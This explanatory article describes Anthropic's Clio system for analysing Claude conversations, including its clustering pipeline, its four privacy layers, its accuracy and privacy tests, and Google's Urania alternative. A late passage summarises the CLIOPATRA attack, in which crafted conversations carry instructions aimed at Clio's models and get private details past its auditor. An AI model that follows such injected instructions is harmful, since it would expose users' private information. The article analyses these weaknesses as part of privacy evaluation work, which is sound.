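# Miles McCain and the privacy design of Anthropic's Clio system

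## What Clio does and what Miles McCain contributed

The AI company Anthropic built Clio ("Claude insights and observations") to learn how people use its AI assistant, Claude, without having staff read their conversations. A Claude model summarises each conversation in a large sample, a clustering program groups the summaries by meaning, and a second Claude model writes a short description of each group. Analysts work from those descriptions. Anthropic made the system public on 12 December 2024. On 24 August 2026 it added a note to its announcement, *Clio* (2024), giving the system's new name, Anthropic Insights.

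Miles McCain, a research engineer at Anthropic, built the version of Clio that he, Tamkin and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024), the technical paper behind the company's announcement of the system. The paper's appendices include the prompts, so an outsider can follow the system step by step and, with some guesswork, rebuild it.

### Why Anthropic built it

A company that runs a chatbot has records of how people use it, but Tamkin and colleagues give four reasons why those records mostly go unused. Users type personal and business secrets into their chats. Staff who read the chats would find the work repetitive and come across distressing material. Competitors would learn about the company's customers from any findings it published. And people send millions of messages a day, far more than a team could read.

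In 2024, outsiders had to rely on public collections of conversations. WildChat, for instance, holds about a million, which researchers gathered by offering free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but its users were not typical. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, they found many people asking for prompts to use in the image generator Midjourney. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the biggest category was building web and mobile apps, at a little over 10% of a million conversations.

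Anthropic also had a safety reason for building Clio. Before releasing a model, a developer runs tests on it and pays people to provoke it into bad behaviour, but both methods catch only the problems someone thought to look for. Clio derives its categories from the conversations themselves. In one case, it grouped chats in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the chats broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but together they led staff to a network of automated spam accounts. Anthropic compares the tool to Google Trends, which shows what large numbers of people search for without showing who searched.

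Clio is designed to group only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is of no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

### McCain's part in the work

According to the contribution statement in the 2024 paper, Alex Tamkin proposed Clio and built a first proof of concept with Deep Ganguli, who heads Anthropic's societal impacts team. Tamkin also led the design and analysis of the experiments and wrote the paper. McCain built the scalable system that produced the results, ran most of the experiments and led the talks with civil society organisations. He also contributed heavily to the experimental design, the analysis and the writing, and he and Tamkin share first authorship. The statement credits a third author, Ankur Rathi, with "deep contributions to the privacy framing and experiments", but it names nobody as the designer of the individual privacy protections.

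The civil society talks included specialists in privacy, safety and civil liberties. Tamkin and colleagues say the talks led to wider testing in languages other than English and a clearer explanation of the privacy mechanisms.

McCain appeared with Tamkin, Ganguli and their colleague Esin Durmus in a 47-minute video released with the paper. Willison (2024), in *Clio*, a blog post published the same day, quotes one of the four as saying that the team is "so far removed from the underlying conversations" that it feels confident about users' privacy, but does not identify the speaker. McCain told Field (2025), in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, an article for The Verge, that he had been surprised the team could be "quite transparent about areas where our existing systems were falling short". For example, the 2024 paper had reported that Anthropic's automatic filters often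 missed sexually explicit text when a user asked Claude to translate it.

McCain also said that Clio covers only what people type and what Claude answers, not what happens afterwards, so "you're left to sort of guess" at the effect on society. He called this a "really important limitation" that makes it harder to study some of the most important problems.

According to Field, McCain was still a research engineer on the societal impacts team in December 2025 and was also working on how people turn to Claude for emotional support. Anthropic (2025) had published a study on that subject in June. With Handa, Tamkin and others, he also co-wrote *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, which uses Clio to match more than four million Claude.ai conversations to the tasks and occupations in US Department of Labor data.

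### From conversations to clusters

A run of Clio begins with a sample. For their published results, Tamkin and colleagues used only the free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai and left out business customers. They sampled in two ways, and the choice affects every percentage in the results. In the first, they drew Claude's replies at random, then kept only the latest drawn reply from each conversation and everything before it. Long conversations were more likely to be included because they had more replies to draw. In the second, they drew whole conversations, each with the same chance. The ranking of top uses was based on the second method, applied to a million conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024. The 10% for app building is therefore a share of conversations, and its share of everything Claude wrote that week could be quite different.

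An analyst can also narrow the sample first. Before the 2024 US elections, the team had a Claude model judge whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, then ran Clio on the ones that did.

Clio then extracts *facets*, which are attributes of a conversation such as its language, its length or what the user asked for. Ordinary code can count the turns, but for the other facets a model reads the conversation and answers a question about it. To find out what a user wanted, Clio asks the model "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" and supplies the opening words of the answer so that every answer has the same form. The model must answer in English, in two sentences at most, and leave out all proper nouns, including the names of people and places. Because the answers are all in English, a Spanish conversation and a Japanese one can land in the same group if the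 users wanted the same thing.

One of the paper's worked examples comes from WildChat. A user asked for a social media caption for a short video called "Why Your Local Small Business Should Be Using Video Marketing?" The model summarized this as a request for a caption for a reel about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses. The summary is accurate enough, but it replaces "video marketing" with the broader "digital marketing". Every later step works from the summary, so details it omits can't be recovered.

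Clio then turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The 2024 version used a publicly available model, all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces 768 numbers per text. The numbers serve as coordinates, so each summary is a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A point's position depends on the question the summary answered, so the same conversation would be in a different place if the question had been about the user's prompting style.

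Clio sorts the points into groups, or *clusters*, using k-means, a standard algorithm several decades old. The operator chooses a number of clusters, k. The program places k centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, reassigns the points, and repeats these steps until the clusters stop changing.

Clio assigns every conversation to exactly one cluster, even if it fits poorly. Tamkin and colleagues concede that conversations form a continuum rather than separate groups, but they found that k-means worked "surprisingly well". Because a continuum has no natural borders, two neighbouring clusters may describe the same behaviour, and the size of any cluster depends partly on where the algorithm drew its boundaries. The number of clusters, k, increases with the sample size and can run to many thousands.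 Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much traffic the network could send before Clio gave it its own cluster.

A second, more capable model then describes each cluster. It receives 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster, along with the 50 summaries from other clusters that lie closest to the cluster's centre. It must write a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that fit the first set but not the second. Without the second set, the model could name a cluster about school mathematics "Help with homework", which would also fit a neighbouring cluster about school history. A sample of 50 covers half of a cluster of a hundred conversations but only a small fraction of one with several thousand, so the description of a large cluster can easily omit a minority theme.

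Clio put the caption request in a cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", which omits the small business and everything else particular to that user. Some of this loss of detail is deliberate, because these same steps include Clio's four privacy layers: two instructions to the models to omit private details, a minimum cluster size and a final check of each description.

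### Building the hierarchy

Several thousand clusters are too many to browse in a flat list, so Clio arranges them in levels, with a few dozen broad categories at the top and the original *base clusters* at the bottom. The team tried standard algorithms for this, but a procedure that leaves most of the decisions to Claude worked better.

Clio builds the hierarchy one level at a time. It computes an embedding for each cluster's name and description, then uses k-means again to group the clusters into neighbourhoods of 40 on average, because the full list might be too long for the model to take in at once. For each neighbourhood, Claude proposes a set of broader categories. It also looks at the nearest clusters just outside, so that a theme on the border between two neighbourhoods is not missed or counted twice. Different neighbourhoods often produce similar proposals, so Claude merges the duplicates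 into a single list. It then assigns the lower clusters, one by one, to the parent that fits best. Clio shuffles the list of parents each time in case the model favours those listed first. Finally, Claude gives each parent a new name and description based on the clusters assigned to it, which may differ from those that prompted the proposal.

A formula sets the number of clusters to aim for at each level:

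n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

Here n_l is the target number of clusters at level l, n_(l−1) is the target for the level below it, n_base and n_top are the numbers at the bottom and the top, and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top clusters and three levels, the ratio of top to base is 0.01. Three levels have two steps between them, so the exponent is 1/2, and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. Each level therefore has a tenth as many clusters as the one below it, which puts 100 in the middle. With four levels, the exponent would be 1/3, and each level would have about 0.215 times as many clusters as the one below it, giving 1,000, 215, 46 and 10. The formula keeps this proportion constant so that an analyst who opens a category finds on average the same number of items inside it at every level.

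These are targets only. The prompts let Claude return anything from half to one and a half times the number, so the middle level in the first example could hold between 50 and 150 clusters. (The main description of the algorithm gives the tolerance as plus or minus 1.5 times the target, which would permit a negative number of clusters and must be a slip.)

In the caption example, Clio placed the base cluster under an intermediate one, "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms", which it placed under the top-level category "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs". The top-level category fits this user well, perhaps better than the intermediate one. But Clio assigns whole clusters to parents, never single conversations. A conversation about a caption for a holiday photo could well be in the same base cluster, and it would then count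 as business marketing in any chart of top-level categories.

Other examples in the same set show how uninformative the top level can be. A question about things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" and a question about graphics-card use while training a language model both ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Analysts who want to learn something specific have to look at the lower levels.

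Analysts can browse the clusters in a tree view or a map view. The tree shows the hierarchy as nested categories. The map places similar clusters close together on a flat surface and reveals finer ones as the analyst zooms in. To draw it, Clio uses an algorithm called UMAP to reduce each conversation's 768 coordinates to two. The map is only for browsing and doesn't affect the published numbers. In both views, an analyst can colour the clusters by other facets, such as the share of conversations in Spanish or the share in which Claude refused, and can see how a cluster has grown or shrunk over time. These overlays produced the paper's comparisons between languages. Willison picked out the finding that Chinese appeared at 4.4 times its base rate in a cluster about writing crime and mystery fiction.

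### Cost, and the models behind it

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. They assume an average conversation of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to measure and price text) and clusters of 100 conversations each.

| Step | Model in 2024 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facets | Claude 3 Haiku | $45.00 |
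| Describing clusters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.75 |
| Building the hierarchy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.06 |

The first reading of the conversations accounts for over 90% of the cost, which is why Anthropic gave that job to Haiku, then its cheap model, whose input tokens cost a twelfth as much as Sonnet's. The estimate is on the low side because it allows for only one model-written facet per conversation, and each additional facet would require another pass through the whole sample. It also omits the privacy check on the finished descriptions. The six cents listed for the hierarchy must be too low as well, since the assignment prompt runs to several hundred words and Clio has to send it once for every lower cluster, but even a hundredfold error there would add only about six dollars. Running Clio costs very little by the standards of an AI company, so a team can afford to repeat a run with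 a differently worded question.

Both models have since been superseded. Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to keep moving Clio to its latest models, partly to improve the privacy safeguards. Anthropic (2026) did not give model versions when it described a trial of the tool with outside researchers, but the procedure is recognisably the same. A researcher chooses a question, such as what kind of guidance a user wants, and Claude answers it for each conversation in the sample. The researcher receives only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each.

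According to the post, the results depend heavily on how the researcher words the question. A badly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and the researcher can't catch this by reading the originals, because Clio is designed to keep people from reading them. Anthropic's staff deal with this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks.

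## The privacy protections and where they do not apply

### What counts as private

Tamkin and colleagues define information as private if it could identify a person, a small number of people or a specific organisation, and give a village of 100 people and a business of 15 as examples. This definition covers more than names and phone numbers, because a description that names nobody can still identify one family in a village. Revealing a startup's name also counts as a leak, even if nobody can tell which employee was typing.

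They turned the definition into a five-point scale, on which 3 and above is acceptable:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies an individual or very small group | Advice on the user's own résumé |
| 2 | Identifies a specific organisation or community | A jingle for a startup, which the user names |
| 3 | Narrows the field to several thousand people | An email inviting family to Springfield, Ohio |
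| 4 | Identifies someone only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | Identifies nobody | An analogy for two data types in the programming language Python |

The scale measures how easily someone could identify the user, regardless of how sensitive the subject is. In the examples that Anthropic gives the scoring model, a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5, while a request for help with a named bubble-tea shop's website gets a 2. Naming a public figure doesn't lower the score, so questions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris also get a 5. The model therefore has to distinguish public figures from private people, which is difficult when a person was once in the local news.

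Sensitivity matters in the newer standard that Anthropic applies to data it shares with outside researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) still covers small groups and organisations, but it sets no fixed group size. Under this standard, narrowing a cluster about swimming to twenty real people is much less serious than narrowing one about ending a relationship to the same number.

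### The four layers

An invented conversation shows what each layer should remove. Nora Feld has a rare inherited muscle disease and lives in Alder Creek, a town of 900 people. She asks Claude to help her write to her employer, Alder Creek Pharmacy, to request shorter shifts.

Protection starts with the conversation summary. The prompt bans proper nouns and all other personal identifiers, and it supplies an opening that describes the answer as "privacy-preserving". This is meant to keep names, addresses and phone numbers out of every later step. Nora's name, town and employer should all disappear, leaving something like "The user asked for help requesting shorter shifts because of a rare muscle disease."

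But "a pharmacist in a small town with a rare muscle disease" contains no proper noun, and most people in the town would still know who it was. The same prompt also works against privacy by telling the model to be descriptive, and to be specific about potentially harmful conversations because monitoring depends on it.

The next layer, the minimum cluster size, is meant to stop Clio from publishing a topic that only one or a few people discuss. Clio has to count accounts as well as conversations, because someone who talked to Claude about her illness every day for a year could fill a cluster alone. If Nora's summary were in a cluster with only a few others, Clio would discard it. More likely, k-means would put it in a large cluster about illness and work, since it has to assign every conversation somewhere. The minimum would then not remove her summary, which may be among the 50 that a model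 reads to write the cluster's description.

Counting accounts has its own weaknesses. One person can open several accounts, and 300 employees of one company asking about the same internal project would form a cluster that looks large enough to protect privacy. A reader can also sometimes recover a suppressed number by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic does not treat this as a privacy harm unless it exposes someone.

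The cluster description should leave out whatever is particular to one user. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic again tells the model to omit private information at this step, but the prompt they print contains no such instruction. It may be in the list of naming criteria, from which they quote only the one about phrasing the name as a command. In the printed prompt, Anthropic does ask for a name that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two, which alone removes a lot of detail. If Nora's summary still mentioned a small-town pharmacist, the other 49 would not, and the cluster should be named something like "Request workplace adjustments for chronic illness". But a detail that most of the cluster shares will survive, so the 300 employees would probably see their project described.

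Finally, the privacy auditor, a Claude model, checks for anything the earlier steps missed. It scores each cluster's name and description on the five-point scale, and Clio removes the clusters that fail. If a description mentioned a small-town pharmacist with a rare muscle disease, the auditor should give it a 1 or a 2, and Clio would then drop the whole cluster, including everyone else's conversations in it. But the auditor receives only the name and description. It lacks the local knowledge that Nora's neighbours have, and it can't check whether an ordinary-looking phrase is used by only one company.

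Tamkin and colleagues accept that these layers also remove useful findings, including some clusters about public figures or organisations. For the 2026 studies by outside researchers, Anthropic staff also read every cluster name and description before handing over the data. Anthropic merged some clusters that were too small to release separately, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities.

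### Why Clio offers no formal guarantee

K-anonymity and differential privacy are two ways to state precisely how much privacy protection a dataset gives. Tamkin and colleagues considered both and found them hard to apply to Clio.

A table has k-anonymity if every person in it shares their identifying details with at least k − 1 others. Suppose a hospital publishes a table with columns for age band, sex, postcode and illness, and k is 10. Someone who knows a patient's age, sex and postcode can't narrow the search to fewer than ten rows, though if all the matching rows list the same illness, they learn it anyway. The hospital has to decide in advance which columns could identify a person, but ordinary text has no columns, and any phrase in it might identify someone.

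Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the published result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one includes Nora's conversations. A procedure M, which must involve some randomness, is differentially private at level ε if the following holds for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including Nora's data or leaving it out can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. An outsider who sees the result learns very little about whether her data was included.

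For a count, the publisher can do this fairly easily by adding random noise, so that 411 might appear as 409 or 414. Adding noise to a sentence is much harder. If a model reads Nora's summary and copies "small-town pharmacist" into a cluster description, that description would have been almost impossible without her summary, so the ratio between its probabilities with and without her is enormous.

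Clio's minimum cluster size resembles k-anonymity in that it groups each conversation with others. But it only guarantees the size of the group and does not restrict the wording of the group's description.

Tamkin and colleagues therefore rely on several imperfect layers and test how much private information gets through. The layers work much better together if they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the summary, description and auditing steps each let through one identifying detail in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, one detail in a million passes all three. If all three steps miss the same details, one in 100 still gets through.

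The three steps that rely on a model probably miss some of the same private details. In 2024, the same Claude model wrote and audited the cluster descriptions, and another Claude model wrote the summaries. A local nickname, or a project name that looks like an ordinary word, could get past all three steps because neither model recognised it as private. The minimum cluster size doesn't depend on a model recognising private details, but it doesn't filter the wording either.

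Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that identifying details could persist through several stages, "especially if failures are correlated". They also name group privacy as a remaining risk, since aggregate data could reveal something sensitive about a community without exposing any one member. For example, a cluster showing that speakers of a minority language ask about asylum claims unusually often could pass all four layers and still harm those speakers.

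"Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use" proposes regular audits and newer Claude models as remedies for privacy failures. Newer models should make fewer mistakes at each step, but they may still make the same mistakes as one another if the same company trained them all in similar ways.

### The exception for safety work

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the privacy auditor, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. It does this because it needs to know which accounts people are using to break its rules before it can act against them.

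For example, when Anthropic found the search-engine spam network in late September 2024, staff had to trace the cluster to the accounts behind it before they could establish that the accounts were working together and remove them. In another case, several accounts with heavy traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude. A rule that every cluster must contain many separate accounts could have hidden these accounts.

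Only a few designated members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team may read the conversations behind a suspicious cluster, and they do so in a secure environment. As of 2024, Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on a Clio cluster, since a cluster can include people who have done nothing wrong.

The same user can appear in both kinds of analysis. If Nora's conversation were in a safety sample, its protection would depend mainly on who could see the results. Findings can also move from research to enforcement, because when a research run reveals violations, Anthropic's standard practice is to pass the aggregated data, without the conversations, to its Safeguards team.

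### Who can see conversations, and whose Clio leaves out

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for users, promises that employees get no access to raw conversations when the company uses Clio for research. Clio processes the conversations in a restricted environment, and only the clusters leave it. A small number of staff can enter that environment and, if they have an authorised business need, open examples from a cluster with a feature called "traces". Staff also read 200 conversations, without the accompanying metadata, to check the summaries for the 2024 paper. The promise therefore covers only routine research with Clio.

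The 2024 results excluded business customers who were on Team or Enterprise plans, reached Claude through the API (the interface for building it into other software), or had "Zero Retention" agreements. However, the safety runs did include some API traffic.

McCain's talks with civil society organisations had a limited effect on these protections, as far as the paper shows. Tamkin and colleagues credit the talks with the wider language testing, the clearer explanations and identifying research priorities, but not with any of the four layers. Participants also raised the question of government access to the data, but the paper describes no change to Clio in response.

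### How the scope has grown since 2024

In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio "does not support analysis based on geography" and listed this among the safeguards against misuse. Nine months later, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) published results by country in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. The report covered more than 150 countries and every US state, and linked to the Clio announcement for its method. McCain was one of the report's six authors.

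They took each conversation's location from its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Clio's summaries still left out places that users mentioned, but the analysis now added a country or state based on that address. In Nora's case, it would add her state but not Alder Creek.

The notes to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* also give minimum sizes, which the 2024 paper does not. A cluster of user requests needs at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. A cell in a table, such as one country or one work task within one country, needs only 15 conversations and 5 accounts. The lower figure is partly justified because the task names come from a fixed government list and can't repeat a user's own words. But in a small country, five accounts could belong to most of the people who do a specialised job. Without the 2024 figures, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic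 has raised or lowered its minimums.

The same report also covered business use, with an analysis of a million API transcripts from August 2025. The transcripts came from customers who accounted for about half of Anthropic's direct API traffic.

Anthropic (2026) continued to publish country and regional breakdowns in its January data release, and later used a February 2026 sample to compare Australian states and territories. By June, Anthropic (2026) had replaced its seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling, which shows use by the hour. It also covered Claude Code and Cowork, its products for longer tasks that Claude does with less supervision.

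For the June report, Anthropic also linked the answers of about 9,700 survey respondents to their use of Claude. It drew up to 20 sessions per person and calculated, for instance, how often each person handed Claude a whole task. Anthropic says it made the link through its privacy-preserving system, and it published the results only for groups, combining occupations with few respondents. The published results are consistent with the help page's statement that Clio's research use involves "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior", but the calculation behind them is hard to reconcile with it because it required a separate usage profile for each respondent.

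## Anthropic's own tests of accuracy and privacy

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio's clusters describe the conversations accurately and whether private details appear in the cluster descriptions. The accuracy tests are more thorough than the privacy tests, partly because a person can check a summary against the original conversation.

### How accurate the clusters are

Reviewers read 200 conversations and judged whether a Claude model had summarized each one accurately. Half were a random sample from Claude.ai, and half were conversations whose last turn Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. The reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate overall and 93% in the random half, which is the better guide to accuracy in a study of ordinary use. The main problem was that in long conversations on several topics, the model left out some of the user's requests and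 tended to keep the harmful ones.

The team also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The mistakes were often small, such as placing a request to analyse a stock in a cluster named "analyze business case studies". Reviewers then judged whether the names of these clusters and a similar number of higher-level clusters fitted their contents.

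| Test | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summaries | 93% | 98% |
| Accurate names for base clusters | 99% | 96% |
| Accurate names for higher-level clusters | 95% | 99% |
| Known topics recovered | 94% | 84% |

The first three rows each measure a single step, so they can't show whether errors build up across steps. For the last row, the team ran Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Staff wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Claude then divided each category into narrower subjects, wrote users' messages in 15 languages and continued the conversations as the assistant.

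Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without the category labels, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy varied little between languages, ranging from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful subjects, including illegal drug manufacture. Tamkin and colleagues attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected the sorting and the quality of the test conversations. Some categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, also overlapped.

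Both figures probably overstate Clio's accuracy. Claude wrote each artificial conversation to fit one category, but Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of real Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, and Clio still puts each of those in a single cluster. The test also gave Clio the correct top-level categories, which it normally has to invent. When the team let Clio invent them, most of the results were sensible, but it put a good part of the geopolitics questions under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

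In August 2026, Anthropic cautioned that the 2024 accuracy figures cover only facets that describe a conversation's topic. It told researchers not to cite them for facets that require Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state. The closest the 2024 tests came to measuring such judgements was a comparison of Claude's and human reviewers' harmfulness ratings for the same 200 conversations, which had a correlation of 0.84.

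Questions that call for a judgement can produce badly misleading results. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault every time. The cluster description can then exaggerate the fault, partly because the prompts for naming clusters slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. A correct answer given without hedging may end up in a cluster about "overconfidence". Anthropic also advises against using the sizes of these clusters to measure how common a behaviour is, since two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. It recommends sorting conversations into a fixed set of categories instead.

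### The privacy test

Tamkin and colleagues tested privacy at three stages of the process with the privacy auditor, which scores text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations failed, with a score of 1 or 2. After the summary step, the share fell to about 1.5%. Almost all of the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

Summarising removed most of the private information, cutting the failing share by about 85%. But in a sample of 5,000 conversations, the 1.5% that still failed amounts to about 75 summaries with identifying details, and any of them could have been among the 50 that a model reads to describe a cluster. No cluster description failed, which is decent evidence that the later steps remove details particular to one user. The team took no measurement between applying the minimum cluster size and writing the descriptions,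 so the test can't separate the effects of those two steps.

It also gives no evidence about Clio's last safeguard, the removal of clusters that fail the audit. Every description passed, so there was nothing to remove. (If the team had scored the descriptions after removing the failures, scores of 1 and 2 would have been impossible, but the paper places the scoring straight after the description step.)

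### How many leaks the test could have missed

The final result is a count of clusters, and there were far fewer clusters than conversations. If a proportion p of all cluster descriptions contain private information, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding none therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only values of p above about 3/n.

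Tamkin and colleagues don't give the number of clusters in the text of the paper, and they are inconsistent about the number of conversations. They write in several places that the test covered 5,000 conversations, but their table of experimental runs lists 25,000, collected from 8 to 14 November 2024. They may have drawn 25,000 and scored only 5,000 of them, but they don't explain the difference.

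If each cluster held 100 conversations, as the team assumed when estimating Clio's costs, a sample of 5,000 conversations would produce 50 clusters, and finding no leaks in them would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to 6%. A sample of 25,000 would produce 250 clusters and lower that limit to 1.2%. The true rate could be zero in either case. But Clio found thousands of clusters in the million conversations behind the published ranking of uses. In a run with 5,000 clusters, a leak rate of 1.2% would mean 60 descriptions with private information, and 6% would mean 300.

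A small sample is also very unlikely to reveal leaks about organisations. For example, if 300 employees of one company asked about the same internal project, their conversations might form a cluster. If they accounted for 300 conversations in a million, a random sample of 5,000 would contain one or two of them, and a sample of 25,000 seven or eight. These would end up in a broader cluster, whose description would probably omit the project. The test could therefore find no leaks of this kind even if they occurred in Clio's full-size runs.

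### The auditor as its own check

Every figure in the privacy test depends on the auditor's scores, so Tamkin and colleagues also tested the auditor on 1,237 cluster descriptions. Of these, 607 were harmless descriptions from a real Clio run. Models and human annotators created the other 630 by inserting fictional private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into harmless descriptions. The auditor classified 98% of the examples correctly.

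That leaves about 25 errors, which the team did not divide into missed leaks and false alarms. Even if all 25 were missed leaks, the auditor would have caught about 96% of the private examples. But people or models chose the details in those examples because they recognised them as private, so they were probably easier for the auditor to spot than the details it misses in practice. A combination of an age, a job and an illness is harder to spot if each is ordinary on its own. If one of the 607 real descriptions contained such a combination and neither the team nor the auditor noticed, the test counted the auditor's answer as correct.

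The team also validated the auditor only on cluster descriptions. Its accuracy on raw conversations and summaries is less clear, so the 10% and 1.5% figures are less reliable than a reader would assume from the 98% figure.

A more basic problem is that the auditor was both Clio's last safeguard and the tool used to measure whether the safeguards worked. The same model also wrote the descriptions, so if it copied an identifying phrase without detecting it, it would probably miss it again as auditor and give the description a 5, and the test would count the leak as a success.

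In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 13 models and 677 people to rate 250 texts, including emails, medical questions and Reddit posts, by how private they were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two Claude models scored 0.86 with each other and the people scored 0.39 among themselves. The models may have agreed because they were right, but if they make the same mistakes, a second Claude model is a poor check on the first. Using a competitor's model might not help much either, since the seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 0.84 as a group.

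Some of the findings favour the auditor. The models' ratings were close to the average human rating, and where they differed, the models tended to rate texts as more private than people did. An auditor with the same tendency would raise false alarms more often than it missed leaks. However, Meisenbacher and colleagues asked for a single rating of how sensitive and how identifying a text was, while Clio's auditor is meant to score only how identifying it is, so the sensitive subjects may explain the models' higher ratings. Human reviewers wouldn't easily settle the question, because the people in the study agreed so little with one another.

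Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on artificial conversations, and they noted that such a test can reveal errors correlated across steps. They could have measured leaks without relying on the auditor by planting invented names, employers and illnesses in those conversations and searching the finished descriptions for them. Instead, they inserted invented details into finished descriptions, which tests the auditor but not the summarising and clustering that come before it.

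The privacy test also used only sampled Claude.ai traffic, with no added conversations designed to get private details past the safeguards. An attacker could write such conversations because Clio's models read whatever users type, including instructions aimed at the models. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked rebuilt copies of Clio in *CLIOPATRA*, and the auditor flagged none of the 163 clusters that had revealed an invented patient's illness.

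### How Anthropic describes the results

Tamkin and colleagues write that the privacy layers together bring the error rate down "to undetectable levels on our internal privacy evaluations". This is accurate if "undetectable" means undetectable by the Claude model used in those evaluations. In the caption to a chart of the same results, they write that private information reaches "very low levels". They go further in the introduction, saying their tests validate that Clio's final outputs "do not contain any private user data".

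In the announcement for general readers, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that all the protections had been "extensively tested", but also that Clio "might not catch certain kinds of private information". On its help page, Anthropic omits that qualification. It tells users that thorough tests and audits have confirmed that research results from Clio "contain no identifiable private information", and refers them to the paper for details. The evidence in the paper supports a narrower claim, that a Claude model found no identifying details in the cluster descriptions for one sample of conversations from November 2024.

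## Outside attacks, a formal alternative and the 2026 audit

### Urania, a similar system with differential privacy

Tamkin and colleagues had found differential privacy hard to apply to written descriptions. Six months after they published Clio, a team at Google Research built a similar system with differential privacy (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Urania*). The team got around the difficulty by giving the model that writes the cluster descriptions only a short list of common keywords, not the conversation summaries.

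Like Clio, Urania starts with a summary and an embedding for each conversation. It then adds random noise in three places. First, it uses a noisy form of k-means, so the positions of the cluster centres depend very little on any one conversation. Second, it counts the conversations nearest to each centre, adds noise to the count and drops the cluster if the noisy count is too low. Third, a model reads a sample of the cluster's summaries, one at a time, and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts for the cluster's description.

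For Nora, the pharmacist with the rare muscle disease, the model might pick "health" and "employment". "Small-town pharmacist" would not be on the list, and one extra vote for "health" is hard to tell from noise. The list itself could leak information, so Liu and colleagues either built it from public conversations or included a keyword only if its noisy count was high enough.

Each noisy step uses up part of a privacy budget, and the budgets add up:

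ε_total = ε_clustering + ε_size + ε_keywords

The keyword step counts only once, even in a run with thousands of clusters, because each conversation belongs to one cluster and can affect only that cluster's keywords. Writing the descriptions adds nothing, since the model works from keywords that are already noisy. (The clustering step also brings in δ, a tiny extra allowance on top of the limit that ε sets.)

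Anthropic has not released Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy that only summarises, clusters and describes. They ran both on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. The totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics found |
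|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Urania found 91% of the topics without any noise, so the noise causes most of the loss in performance. At the strictest setting, the noise left many cluster centres with no conversations nearby, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even that setting, an ε of 5, gives a loose privacy guarantee, since a single conversation can make a result up to 148 times more likely.

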